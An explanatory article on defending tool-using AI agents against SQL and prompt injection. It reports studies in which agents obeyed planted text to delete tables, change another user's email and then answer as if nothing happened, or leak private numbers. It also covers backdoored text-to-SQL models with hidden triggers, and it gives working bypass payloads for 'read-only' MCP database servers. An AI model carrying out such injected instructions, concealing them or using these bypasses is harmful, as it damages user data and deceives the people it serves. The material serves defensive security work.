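# Security policies against SQL injection and jailbreaks in tool-using AI agents

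## What are SQL injection, prompt injection and jailbreaks in an agent that uses tools?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It acts by calling other software, for example to look up an order, change an address or send an email. Much of the information agents work with is in databases, and most business databases take commands in SQL (Structured Query Language). Anyone who can influence the text an agent reads may therefore be able to influence the commands that reach the database.

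Web developers have dealt with an older form of this problem, SQL injection, since the 1990s. They have a dependable fix, but it applies only partly to agents. Companies that run agents therefore combine it with permissions inside the database, checks on each action the agent attempts, filters on incoming text, and training that makes the model harder to manipulate.

### SQL injection and its fix

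A SQL database keeps its data in tables. `SELECT` reads rows from a table, `INSERT` adds rows, `UPDATE` changes them and `DELETE` removes them. A `WHERE` clause limits a command to the rows that meet some condition. Suppose an online bookshop has an account page with a box for a username. The program behind the page pastes whatever the visitor types into a half-written query, so that the username `tom` produces this:

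```sql
SELECT email, address FROM customers WHERE username = 'tom'
```

Now a visitor types `tom' or '1'='1` into the box. The program pastes that in too, and the database receives:

```sql
SELECT email, address FROM customers WHERE username = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The visitor's quotation mark closes the username early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the page returns every customer's email and address. This is SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes text that the programmer intended as data.

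The standard fix is the parameterised query. The developer fixes the structure in advance, with a placeholder where the value will go, and the program sends the value separately:

```sql
SELECT email, address FROM customers WHERE username = ?
-- value, sent separately: tom' or '1'='1
```

The hostile input comes from the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for developers. With a placeholder, the database looks for a customer whose username is literally that whole string, and presumably finds nobody. No input can change what the query does, because the database already has the whole command before any input arrives. The guide strongly discourages the older practice of escaping, which means rewriting dangerous characters in the input before inserting it into the query, because escaping cannot guarantee protection in every case.

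Parameterised queries have two limits, and both matter more once a model is involved. First, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name, column name or sort direction. For those, OWASP recommends that the program choose from a fixed list in its own code. Second, a placeholder doesn't stop a user from entering a valid value that belongs to someone else. If a page looks up orders by customer number and a visitor changes 5 to 6, the query will return customer 6's orders unless the program also checks that the visitor is allowed to see them.

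### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Without tools, as Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, puts it, the model suggests steps and the user becomes its hands. Tools remove the user from that position. The usual arrangement is a loop:

1. The agent's software assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message.
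2. The model reads the prompt and writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function with arguments that the model has written.
3. Ordinary software runs the function.
4. The software adds the result to the prompt, and the model reads everything again. The loop continues until the model writes an answer for the user.

In the fourth step, the model reads any row returned by the database in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions.

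Most agents need to reach many different systems, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting them. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for linking agents to business tools. According to the announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. In the same announcement, a director at Honeycomb, a maker of system-monitoring software, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service.

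An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, such as access to a calendar, a code repository or a database. The agent's software asks the server for a list of its tools and gets back each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. When the model writes a tool call, a client inside the agent's software forwards it to the server, which does the work and returns the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model picks which tool to call, and when, based on its context.

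According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), an MCP server is designed to receive only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host, the application that runs the agent. A database server therefore gets a query without the conversation that led to it, and cannot directly check whether the customer asked for anything like it. An MCP server is also an ordinary web API (a program that other programs can send requests to). It will take requests from any client able to send them, as PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* warns, so an attacker may not need to go through the model.

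### A bookshop with a support agent

Suppose the bookshop now adds a support agent to its website. Its database has three tables. `customers` holds names, emails and addresses. `orders` holds what each customer bought and where the parcel is. `support_tickets` holds complaints and questions, in the customers' own words. Customer number 5 has logged in and asks where a book has got to. The agent has one tool, `execute_sql`, and the model writes this call:

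```json
{
  "name": "execute_sql",
  "arguments": {
    "query": "SELECT title, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5"
  }
}
```

The tool server runs the query using a database account that can read and change all three tables, and returns one row. The model's reply to customer 5 is that the book shipped on Tuesday.

The MCP specification includes a tool of this kind as an example. It is named `execute_sql`, and one of its arguments is described as "The SQL query to execute". Such a tool is attractive because it can answer questions that nobody at the shop foresaw. However, a parameterised query works because a developer wrote the command beforehand and left gaps only for values, and here the model supplies the command itself as the argument. If the server sent the whole query as a value, the database would store it or compare it like any other string and would never run it. The shop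 could ask the model to write its queries with placeholders and supply the values separately. That would stop a stray quotation mark in a book title from breaking a query, but it would not stop the model from writing `DELETE FROM orders`.

The attacker does not need to know SQL. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) gives an example in which the model translates a plain English request to dump the users table into `SELECT * FROM users`. The whole query is valid SQL, so it has no stray quotation marks for a filter to catch.

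The shop could instead give the agent a narrower tool, such as `get_orders`, with the SQL already written and a placeholder for the customer number. The old fix then works again, but the agent can answer only the questions its developers anticipated. If the model fills in the customer number, it can still enter 6 instead of 5. It is safer to take the number from the login session, so that the model can't change it. None of this protects the prompt, where instructions and outside text still mix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that models have no equivalent of the placeholder.

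### Who is attacking whom

People use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely, often for the same thing. The bookshop makes it easier to pull them apart.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its training or its operator's rules forbid. The person who types it wants the forbidden result. If customer 5 coaxes the support agent into explaining how to pick a neighbour's lock, the customer has bypassed a refusal that the developer trained into the model. The attack would work just as well on a model with no tools or database.

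Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, as when customer 5 asks for other customers' addresses in a message disguised as a notice from the shop's management. It is indirect if the text sits in content that the model reads while doing its job. For example, customer 9 files a support ticket that contains instructions for the agent. A week later, customer 5 asks whether other buyers had trouble with the same e-book, the agent searches the tickets, and customer 9's text enters the prompt. If the model follows it, customer 9 is steering an agent that is working for customer 5, who may never notice. Web pages and emails can also carry such text, and Microsoft pointed out in April 2026 that tool descriptions supplied by a malicious MCP server can too.

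The programmer Simon Willison (2024) has complained that people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text. He named it after SQL injection, where a program joins text in the same way. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the model's safety training.

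Usage is not fully settled. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 account of prompt injection tied it closely to jailbreaks, and its 2025 account separates direct from indirect injection more clearly but still counts as injection any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. The terms also overlap. If the shop's instructions tell the agent to discuss only the customer's own orders, and customer 5 persuades it to ignore that rule, the message is a direct prompt injection by Willison's test. It is also a jailbreak in the broad sense, which includes breaking the operator's rules, so the choice of label matters little in that case.

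How much an attacker can steal depends on whether the attacker is the logged-in user. If customer 5 is logged in and attacks the agent, a database tool limited to customer 5's rows leaves little to steal. The same limit protects all other customers if customer 9 attacks through a ticket that the agent reads during customer 5's conversation, but the agent can still reach customer 5's address and orders.

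### The confused deputy

The underlying pattern is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write usage statistics into its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive their debugging output, and one user named the billing file. When the compiler passed that name to the operating system, the system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

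Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. The term "confused deputy" has since been used for a privileged program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Tymshare first patched the system so that the compiler could specify which authority it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it, so a user who cannot open the billing file cannot direct the compiler to it.

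Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the bookshop's agent acts for one user with access that extends beyond that user. It serves customer 5 through a database account that can reach every customer. Anyone can mention a customer number in a query, just as anyone could mention a file name to the compiler. The MCP specification makes a similar point about handles, the identifiers a server issues so a model can refer back to a shopping cart or an open transaction. On a server that authenticates its callers, a handle is a name, not a capability, so the server should check the caller's rights to it on every call.

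### Where a defence can sit

A defence can go in five places between customer 5's message and the shop's tables. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sort their defences into prompt, model, application and network layers, but for an agent with a database it helps to split the application layer more finely.

| Place | What passes through it in the bookshop | Defences that can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The shop's instructions, customer 5's message, rows from earlier queries | Filters that label suspicious text; markings that set outside text apart as data |
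| Model | The step from prompt to tool call | Training to refuse forbidden requests and to ignore planted instructions |
| Tool call | `execute_sql` and the query the model wrote | A policy layer that allows, denies or escalates the call; human approval |
| Tool server | The query, on its way to the shop's database account | Narrow tools with parameterised queries; ownership checks; separate tools for reading and writing |
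| Database | The query, under that account's permissions | Database roles; row-level security, which limits the rows a session can see or change |

A prompt filter checks text before anyone knows what query it will lead to. The tool call is a natural place to check the query itself, because the query has been written but hasn't run yet. MCP has no built-in, mandatory policy check before a call executes, so the shop has to add one. The July 2026 version of the protocol makes part of that easier by putting the tool's name in a header that a network gateway can read. But the name of a tool like `execute_sql` reveals little, since it is the same for a harmless lookup and a deletion.

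The specification also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. That makes sense for a programmer watching an agent work on her own files. In the bookshop, the human is customer 5, who probably cannot read SQL and may be the attacker. Staff would have to approve the calls instead, which would delay routine requests such as parcel lookups, so approval is better suited to rare and drastic actions.

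The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises that the tool server check ownership against the caller's identity on every call and have access only to what its tools need. Its example is a GitHub system that keeps the agent's MCP server read-only and sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions. The database comes last and can check every query that reaches it, regardless of who or what wrote it. But it can only enforce distinctions it has the information to make. If the bookshop's agent logs in with the same account for every customer and passes along nothing else to identify them, the database cannot distinguish a query made on behalf of customer 5 from one made on behalf of customer 6.

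## How does a message to an agent become a harmful database query?

A message can damage a database only if the model writes a harmful query and the account that runs the query has permission to run it. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) gave a chatbot an account that could read, change and delete everything in its database, which left the model as the only safeguard. They then tried to make the model write harmful SQL, and named this kind of attack prompt-to-SQL injection.

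*On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) had already shown that tools such as AI2SQL and ChatGPT would write harmful SQL if a question contained certain text, but those tools did not run the queries they wrote. Pedro and colleagues connected the model to a live database.

### A job site with a chatbot

Their test application was a job-listing site with one table of users and one of job postings. Visitors could ask a chatbot which London jobs paid best, for example. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and version 0.0.189 of LangChain, a library that connects language models to databases and other software. It answered a question in four steps:

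1. LangChain filled in a template with general instructions, the structure of the database and the user's question. The template set out labelled fields for the question, the SQL query, the result and the answer.
2. The model completed the query field and stopped there. Otherwise it would have gone on to invent a result.
3. LangChain ran whatever was in the query field.
4. LangChain added the returned rows to the text, and the model completed the answer field.

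LangChain calls this arrangement a chain, which allows one query per question. LangChain also offered a SQL agent, which can run several queries before answering. Pedro and colleagues attacked both, running each attack 30 times.

| Set-up | Attack | Success, chain | Success, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions in the prompt | Delete a table | 100% | 100% |
| No restrictions in the prompt | Change another user's record | 100% | 100% |
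| No restrictions in the prompt | Read out the users table | 100% | 100% |
| Restrictions, attacker uses the chatbot | Delete a table despite a read-only rule | 100% | 100% |
| Restrictions, attacker uses the chatbot | Read another user's data despite a privacy rule | 100% | 100% |
| Attacker plants text in a record | Change the answer that another user gets | 100% | 60% |
| Attacker plants text in a record | Change a user's email address, then answer as usual | Not possible | 100% |

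The first three attacks needed no trickery. A plain English request to change John Doe's phone number produced a correct `UPDATE` command, and LangChain ran it.

Each 100% figure means that a single prompt, which the researchers had already found to work, kept working when they repeated it with the model's randomness setting at zero. The figures don't show how many other prompts the researchers had to discard before finding one that worked.

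### Why "only run SELECT" failed

The obvious defense is to forbid harmful queries in the prompt. Pedro and colleagues added a rule to the prompt template telling the model to write only `SELECT` queries, and to put the word REFUSE in the query field if anyone asked it to change or delete data. The rule worked at first. When a message told the model to ignore its instructions and delete the users table, the model wrote REFUSE.

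A longer message worked. It contained a fake record, in LangChain's own labelled fields, of the same request being made and the deletion succeeding. The message then repeated the request, and the model filled in the query field the same way as in the fake record.

LangChain did not enforce the rule by checking that the query field held a `SELECT`. The rule was only text in the prompt, and the attacker could add text to the same prompt. Pedro and colleagues concluded that the preceding context and the overall structure of the prompt heavily influence what the model writes, so a fake precedent in the right format could override an earlier instruction. A longer rule with examples of attacks would probably have stopped this message, but they knew of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every input. One of the defences they tested, a database account without write permission,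 blocks the deletion whatever the model writes.

The privacy rule failed in a similar way. LangChain put the logged-in user's ID into the prompt, along with an instruction to return only that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for rows where the user ID was both 2 and 1, so the database found none. But when user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the condition that the ID be 1. The correct ID was still in the prompt, but it didn't protect user 2's data because the model could leave it out of the query.

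### One query or several

The last two attacks are indirect prompt injections, planted in job descriptions, which anyone could post on the site. One malicious description contained the claim that there were no job postings. When another user asked what jobs were available, the chain retrieved all the descriptions, including the malicious one, and answered that there were none. The agent gave this false answer in only 60% of runs. In the rest, it left out the malicious posting or listed it alongside the real ones.

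Planted text can do little worse than this in a chain, because the model reads the rows after its one query has run and can then only write the answer. In an agent, the rows go back into the loop, and the model can respond to them with another query.

In the final attack, a planted job description led the agent to replace a named user's email address with the attacker's. On many sites, this lets the attacker take over the account, because password resets go to that address. The agent then queried the job postings again and answered the original question without mentioning the malicious entry, so the person who had asked about jobs saw an ordinary answer.

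The bookshop's support agent has the same weakness if it can run several queries through a database account that has write access. Pedro and colleagues repeated all their attacks on an open-source shop application with data on about 212,000 books, and put the planted text in product reviews.

### The same attacks on seven models

Other models were vulnerable as well as GPT-3.5. Pedro and colleagues tested seven models against the four attacks that involved restricted prompts or planted text, leaving out the three unrestricted attacks because they were trivial on every model. Five of the models could run both the chain and the agent reliably: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and the open model Vicuna. Both restriction bypasses and the answer manipulation worked on all five, with the chain and with the agent.

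The email attack worked fully on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, it changed the address, but the model then either revealed traces of the attack in its answer or kept repeating the update without answering. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble with complex instructions, not to their detecting the attack. They could not reproduce the attack on GPT-4. (One sentence in the paper lists the privacy bypass as the attack that failed on GPT-4, but the results table lists the email attack, which fits the surrounding discussion.) GPT-4 was the hardest model to attack overall and required more elaborate prompts.

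The other two models, Guanaco and Tulu, made too many mistakes to run as agents. They were vulnerable as chains wherever they worked well enough to test.

The study appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE two years later, as *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025). By then the team had also found such flaws in five real applications.

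### How newer models and systems fare

These results are now dated. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, and simple orders to ignore previous instructions no longer reliably changed what the models did. However, the researchers did not refine their prompts, as a determined attacker would.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) put more work into the attack and also gave the database proper access control. In their set-up, an orchestrator model divides a user's request between specialised agents. One, the SQL agent, queries a staff database, and another sends emails. Social security numbers are stored in a private table that the SQL agent can open only for a privileged user, so an attacker without that privilege can't get them by asking the system directly.

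The attacker plants text in a public field, the name of a department. When a privileged user later asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in, the query returns the planted text with the row. The text leads the SQL agent to fetch the private numbers and the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. Every access check passes because the user is entitled to see the table, which makes this another confused deputy attack.

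Naik and colleagues tested ten wordings of the attack on five models from 2025. When the attacker did not know the structure of the database, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in 7 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56. These are averages over all ten wordings, but an attacker would use the most effective one. With the most elaborate wording, GPT-4.1 leaked the numbers once in 10 to 17 questions.

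OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did not leak data in those runs, and Sonnet 4 often pointed out that the planted text was suspicious. Sonnet 4 was less reliable in other setups. When there was no email agent and the planted text asked for the private data to be copied into the public table, it complied about once in 78 runs on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. When it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini was the SQL agent, the system leaked once in every 6 to 9 questions, because the weaker model paraphrased the planted instruction and removed the signs that Sonnet 4 might have caught.

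Even at a rate of 1 in 500, a company of 100 people who each ask one question a day that touches the planted record would have a leak about every five days.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, looked at more recent models and at commercial products. A data agent, in their usage, is an agent that answers analytical questions by running SQL and other code over a company's data. They devised 14 attack techniques, wrote 25 versions of each to suit real database structures, and ran them against four open-source systems and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. They also ran one open-source system, DB-GPT, with four different models. These are the success rates for four of the techniques:

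| Technique | DB-GPT with Sonnet 4.6 | DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query injection | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| Piecing together protected data | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% | 0% | 12% |
| Inducing a very expensive query | 8% | 12% | 24% | 32% | 24% | 12% |
| Planting a forged policy document | 44% | 28% | 28% | 36% | 80% | 88% |

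Query injection is the closest to what Pedro and colleagues did. The attacker plants SQL in a table cell or a column comment, and the model includes it in the next query it writes. An attack counted as a success if it had any unauthorised effect. With 25 versions per technique, the gap between 48% and 24% is six attacks, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable. But none of the four models eliminated the problem, and a model that did well on one technique often did badly on another.

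Databricks blocked all 25 query injections, and in many of the hijacking attempts that failed, its agent cited a policy it had to follow. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for keeping firm policy instructions in the prompt throughout a session. They may be right, but they tested Databricks from the outside, with its normal data permissions switched on, so it is hard to tell how much the instructions contributed.

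The other three rows show that a query can do harm without looking like an attack. Suppose a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, and then for the total in all regions except North. If North has only one taxpayer, the difference between the two answers reveals what that person paid, although both queries were allowed. The worst of the resource-heavy queries came from an open-source system called LAMBDA, which tried to pair every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, and the agent stopped responding for half an hour. An attacker can also upload a forged policy document that looks newer or more detailed than the real one, and the agent may then calculate a figure by the attacker's rules. Both commercial products did very badly against forged documents.

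Attacks on general tool-using agents succeed less often against more recent models. On one of two test sets in *On Task, Off Track* (2026), harmful instructions planted close to the user's own task succeeded on the first attempt in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 9.5% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models trained to write harmful queries

All of these attacks work on a model that its developer trained in good faith. An attacker who can tamper with the training can instead plant a backdoor. Many developers download ready-made text-to-SQL models, which are specialised in turning questions into queries, from public sites such as Hugging Face. An attacker can take a clean model, train it further on examples that include some poisoned ones, and upload the result. Each poisoned example pairs a harmful query with a question that has an unusual feature (the trigger). The finished model behaves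 normally until someone's question contains the trigger, and then it produces a harmful query.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, built such models with a method they call ToxicSQL. Their triggers included the word "sudo" at the start of a question and two question marks at the end. Applied to the bookshop, a question from customer 5 that ended in two question marks might produce this:

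```sql
SELECT title, status FROM orders -- WHERE customer_id = 5
```

In SQL, two hyphens start a comment, so the database ignores everything after them and returns every customer's orders. Other versions of the backdoor added a condition that is always true, made the database wait for hours, or appended a command to delete the table.

Poisoning 0.44% of the training examples, or roughly 31 out of 7,000, was enough to make a model called T5-Base write a working harmful query for 79.41% of the questions that contained the trigger. The highest success rate in the main tests was 85.81%. At 0.11%, the model did not learn the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed in most cases, so a developer testing the model before use would probably notice nothing wrong. The backdoor also worked on databases that the model had not seen in training.

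Lin and colleagues then checked the harmful queries with two SQL tools, SQLFluff and SQLLint, and both missed every one. These tools mostly look at style and syntax, so the result is weaker than it sounds. Given a query that would make the database sleep for 9,999 seconds, SQLFluff reported a missing line break. Lin and colleagues suggest flagging suspicious elements such as comment marks, `SLEEP` and `DROP` for review. More worryingly, further training on clean examples, which a careful developer might well do, did not remove the backdoor and sometimes strengthened it.

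The experiments used small models, mostly with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the large commercial models that most agents run on. The method was already known in 2023, when *TrojanSQL* reported success rates of up to 99% for backdoors in smaller fine-tuned models and up to 89% for systems that prompt a large language model. But careful prompting will not protect a developer who downloads a specialised model with such a backdoor, because the trigger can be a harmless-looking punctuation mark in an honest user's question.

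### The model as a carrier

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify prompt-to-SQL injection as one of a family of LLM-mediated web attacks. In their account, the model usually passes the attacker's influence to another component that already accepted input with too few checks. That component may be a database, a web page that displays whatever the model writes, or a program that runs operating-system commands. They describe eight such attacks, each named after an older web vulnerability. Five have documented examples, and the other three are scenarios they constructed by analogy.

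In one documented case, the older weakness was a missing check that the customer owned the order. A company's support chatbot passed order numbers from customers' messages to a lookup function, and the numbers followed a predictable pattern. A researcher could guess other people's order numbers, ask about those orders, and receive the customers' email and delivery addresses.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested how much the choice of model matters by building a concert-ticket site with a deliberate vulnerability. Its assistant could fetch any web address, including administration pages that outsiders cannot reach. They tried four attacks that asked the assistant to fetch those pages, running each one ten times per model. Llama 3.3 complied every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 3 Pro refused two of the attacks but deleted a user or an event in all ten trials of another.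 The ten trials ran within a single conversation, so they are not independent, but the models still differed greatly in whether they let an attacker exploit the same vulnerability.

Adding a list of permitted addresses to the prompt stopped all four attacks on every model. The list was less reliable against an instruction hidden in a concert review, with a claim that the list had been extended. With the list in place, this attack's successes on the open model GPT-oss fell from five in ten trials to none, but on Llama 3.3 they rose from six in ten to all ten.

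The carrier account fits the deleted tables and stolen records well, and it suggests a practical remedy of fixing the component at the end of the path. It fits the false answer on the job site less well. There, the query was the one the user needed, and the database returned the right rows. The harm came when the model read the attacker's sentence in those rows, and no restriction on the query would have prevented it.

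## Why do "read-only" database tools let writes through?

The bookshop's support agent mostly looks things up, so the shop might give it a database tool with a read-only mode, which many MCP servers for SQL databases offer. This mode is meant to stop an attacker from deleting orders or changing email addresses, even if the attacker controls the whole query. It often fails because the server must check that the SQL is harmless before the database runs it, and many servers do this with shortcuts that an attacker can get around.

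Hildebrand (2026), in *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, examined 19 such servers and found vulnerabilities in 18, each within 30 minutes. That is very little time to find a flaw in a control that a company might rely on to protect its customer data. The talk's abstract doesn't say how Hildebrand chose the servers, so the vulnerable share may be lower among "read-only" SQL MCP servers in general.

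According to Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, an earlier stage of the work covered a smaller set of 14 servers, including the official MariaDB server, and Hildebrand published a series about their bypasses in July 2026. Some servers had incomplete lists of forbidden words, some let a second statement through, and some pasted a tool's arguments straight into SQL. The post's details deserve some caution because Vivek's company sells an alternative to these servers and the post misdates a 2025 study to April 2026. But public reports on individual servers describe all three mistakes.

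### A transaction that the query can end

Anthropic published an example MCP server for PostgreSQL (Postgres), an open-source database. The server relied on read-only transactions to block writes and didn't inspect queries. A transaction is a group of commands that a database handles as a unit. `COMMIT` ends a transaction and keeps its changes, and `ROLLBACK` ends it and discards them. If a program opens a transaction as read-only, Postgres refuses every write until the transaction ends.

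Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) goes through the server's code. For each tool call, the server did four things:

1. It took an open database connection from a shared pool.
2. It started a read-only transaction.
3. It sent Postgres whatever SQL the model had written.
4. It sent `ROLLBACK` and put the connection back in the pool.

If the model wrote `DELETE FROM orders`, Postgres would refuse with an error. However, the function that sent the query accepted several statements at once, separated by semicolons. An attacker could therefore get the model to end the transaction first:

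```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;    -- sent by the server
COMMIT; DELETE FROM orders;     -- written by the model
ROLLBACK;                       -- sent by the server, too late
```

After `COMMIT`, the connection returns to its normal state and the deletion succeeds. The final `ROLLBACK` only produces a warning that there is no transaction to roll back. In Datadog's demonstration, the second statement deleted every table in the database.

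Datadog calls this a SQL injection, even though the tool is meant to run any SQL it receives. `COMMIT` closes the transaction early, just as a quotation mark closed the username early on the bookshop's old account page.

A database account without write permission would have blocked the deletion, and Datadog recommends using one in any case. But an attacker could still end the transaction and set a one-millisecond time limit on queries. Pooled connections keep their settings between calls, so almost any later query on the same connection, including other users' queries, would fail until the server replaced the connection.

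With Datadog's patch, the server sends each query as a prepared statement, which Postgres parses before running and limits to one command. Prepared statements are usually used for parameterised queries, but here the model still writes the whole query, so there are no separate values to protect and the patch uses them only for the one-command limit. The server also closes the connection after every call so that no setting carries over. The model can still send `COMMIT` on its own, but no other command can run after it in the same call.

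The first fixed version came out more than four months after the flaw was first reported. A security researcher reported it on November 27, 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Datadog found it independently and reported it, with a patch, on April 1, 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy of the server, received the patch on April 9 and released a fixed version that day. Anthropic fixed its source code on May 29 and archived the project the same day, along with other servers it considered unready for production. But it didn't release the fixed version on NPM, where most developers get such packages. When Datadog published its study on August 21, developers were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

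The website Node.js Security traces a read-only bypass in another MCP server to the same mistaken assumption, that `client.query()` runs only one query.

### Lists of forbidden words

A server can also reject any query that contains a word that signals a write, such as `INSERT` or `DROP`. This is a denylist, so its author has to think of every way a query can change that particular database, in every spelling the database accepts.

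Amazon Web Services (AWS) used a denylist in its open-source MCP server for Postgres. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, disclosed on September 4, 2026, that the list was incomplete and that crafted SQL could modify data in read-only mode. An attacker could do this without logging in, by placing the SQL in content that the server would process when a legitimate user worked with it, which makes indirect prompt injection a natural route.

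A separate article with the same title, *CVE-2026-85787*, compares the code before and after the fix. The old list included `SET`, a command that changes a connection's settings. The Postgres function `set_config` does the same thing, but the check missed it because it looked for `SET` as a whole word, and an underscore counts as part of a word. If a shop stores the logged-in customer's number in such a setting, a query could change it and read another customer's data. The old check also missed function names in double quotation marks, which Postgres treats as the same names. Version 1.1.7, released on June 25, closed these gaps more than two months before the bulletin appeared.

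The same release fixed a more serious gap, which AWS disclosed on September 9. The `COPY` command normally moves data between a table and a file, but one form of it passes the data to a program on the database server. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), the read-only check let this form through, so an attacker could run operating-system commands. The attack worked only if the company ran its own Postgres server and had given the agent's account either full administrator rights or permission to run programs.

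AWS's server for MySQL had a similar problem, where an attacker could use inline comments to get a forbidden statement past the check. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the MySQL account's permissions are the effective boundary. In both Postgres bulletins, AWS describes an account with minimal privileges as "the strongest control".

ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their MySQL databases, offers agents a tool named `run_sql_readonly`. The tool combined a denylist with two other weaknesses. According to Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774*, it converted each query to capitals, rejected it if it contained any of a fixed list of strings, and accepted it if it began with a permitted word such as `SELECT`. It then sent the original text over a connection that allowed multiple statements.

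Sawicki sent a harmless `SELECT` followed by a command to rename a table. Renaming wasn't on the list of blocked commands, so MySQL ran both. The tool returned only the result of the `SELECT`, with no sign of the rename. Sawicki found it by checking the database directly. The next query through the tool failed with the error "Commands out of sync", because the server had put the connection back in its pool without reading the second result. The list also omitted commands that lock tables or end other users' sessions.

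To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed access to the tool, and the tool had to be using a database account that could make changes. Sawicki reproduced the flaw in versions 4.0.6 to 4.0.8 and says 4.0.9 fixes it. OSV, a public database of software flaws, instead lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.8 in its record *CVE-2026-48774* (2026), so a company with a version from either range should probably upgrade.

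### Checks that cover only part of the input

The simplest read-only check looks at the first word of a query. For example, an MCP server from the developer ExecuteAutomation had a `read_query` tool that rejected any query not beginning with `SELECT`. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) gives two reasons why this check fails.

First, a query can begin with `SELECT` and continue with another statement after a semicolon. Second, even if the server allows only one statement, a `SELECT` can call functions, which can do almost anything. If the bookshop's developers have written a function that cancels an order, then `SELECT cancel_order(17)` cancels order 17. Postgres also has built-in functions with side effects. The advisory shows how to use one of them to end another user's running query, which an attacker could do repeatedly to keep the database from doing useful work.

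The security company Akamai found the same first-word check in the MCP server for Apache Pinot, a database for analysing live data. Akamai had used an automated tool, partly based on AI, to review about 300 official MCP servers. The Pinot server also had a more serious flaw. It accepted requests from any computer that could reach it, without requiring a login, so an attacker didn't have to trick an agent.

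GitLab's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026) covers this missing login, not the first-word check. The server passed each request to Pinot under its own credentials, which made it a confused deputy for anyone on the network. Its other tools could create table structures and change table settings, so an attacker didn't need to get a write past the query check. Akamai reports that StarTree, the company that develops the server, added a login option in October 2025, two weeks after hearing from the researchers. According to GitLab, the option was still off by default in version 3.0.1.

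The server for Apache Doris, another analytics database, had much stronger safeguards. It verified each user's identity, assigned the user a clearance level and validated every query. But it did not check the database name, one of five arguments to the function that ran queries. The server added this name to the front of the query, so an attacker could put whole SQL statements in the name field. The validator checked only the first part of the combined text, so it could miss them. Apache released a patch on December 30, 2025, about a month after Akamai's report.

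A placeholder can't stand for a database name, so the safe option is again a fixed list of permitted names. GitLab's *CVE-2026-11529* (2026) records a similar oversight in a community-made server for MySQL, where the SQL injection came in through the address of a resource that the agent asked to read.

The third server in Akamai's report, for Alibaba's database service, had no query check to bypass. One of its tools gave table descriptions to anyone who could connect, and Alibaba decided not to change it.

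### From SQL injection back to prompt injection

In most of these cases, an attacker can use prompt injection to get harmful SQL to the database. An attacker can also do the reverse, using SQL injection to put text into the database, where an agent will later read it as part of its prompt.

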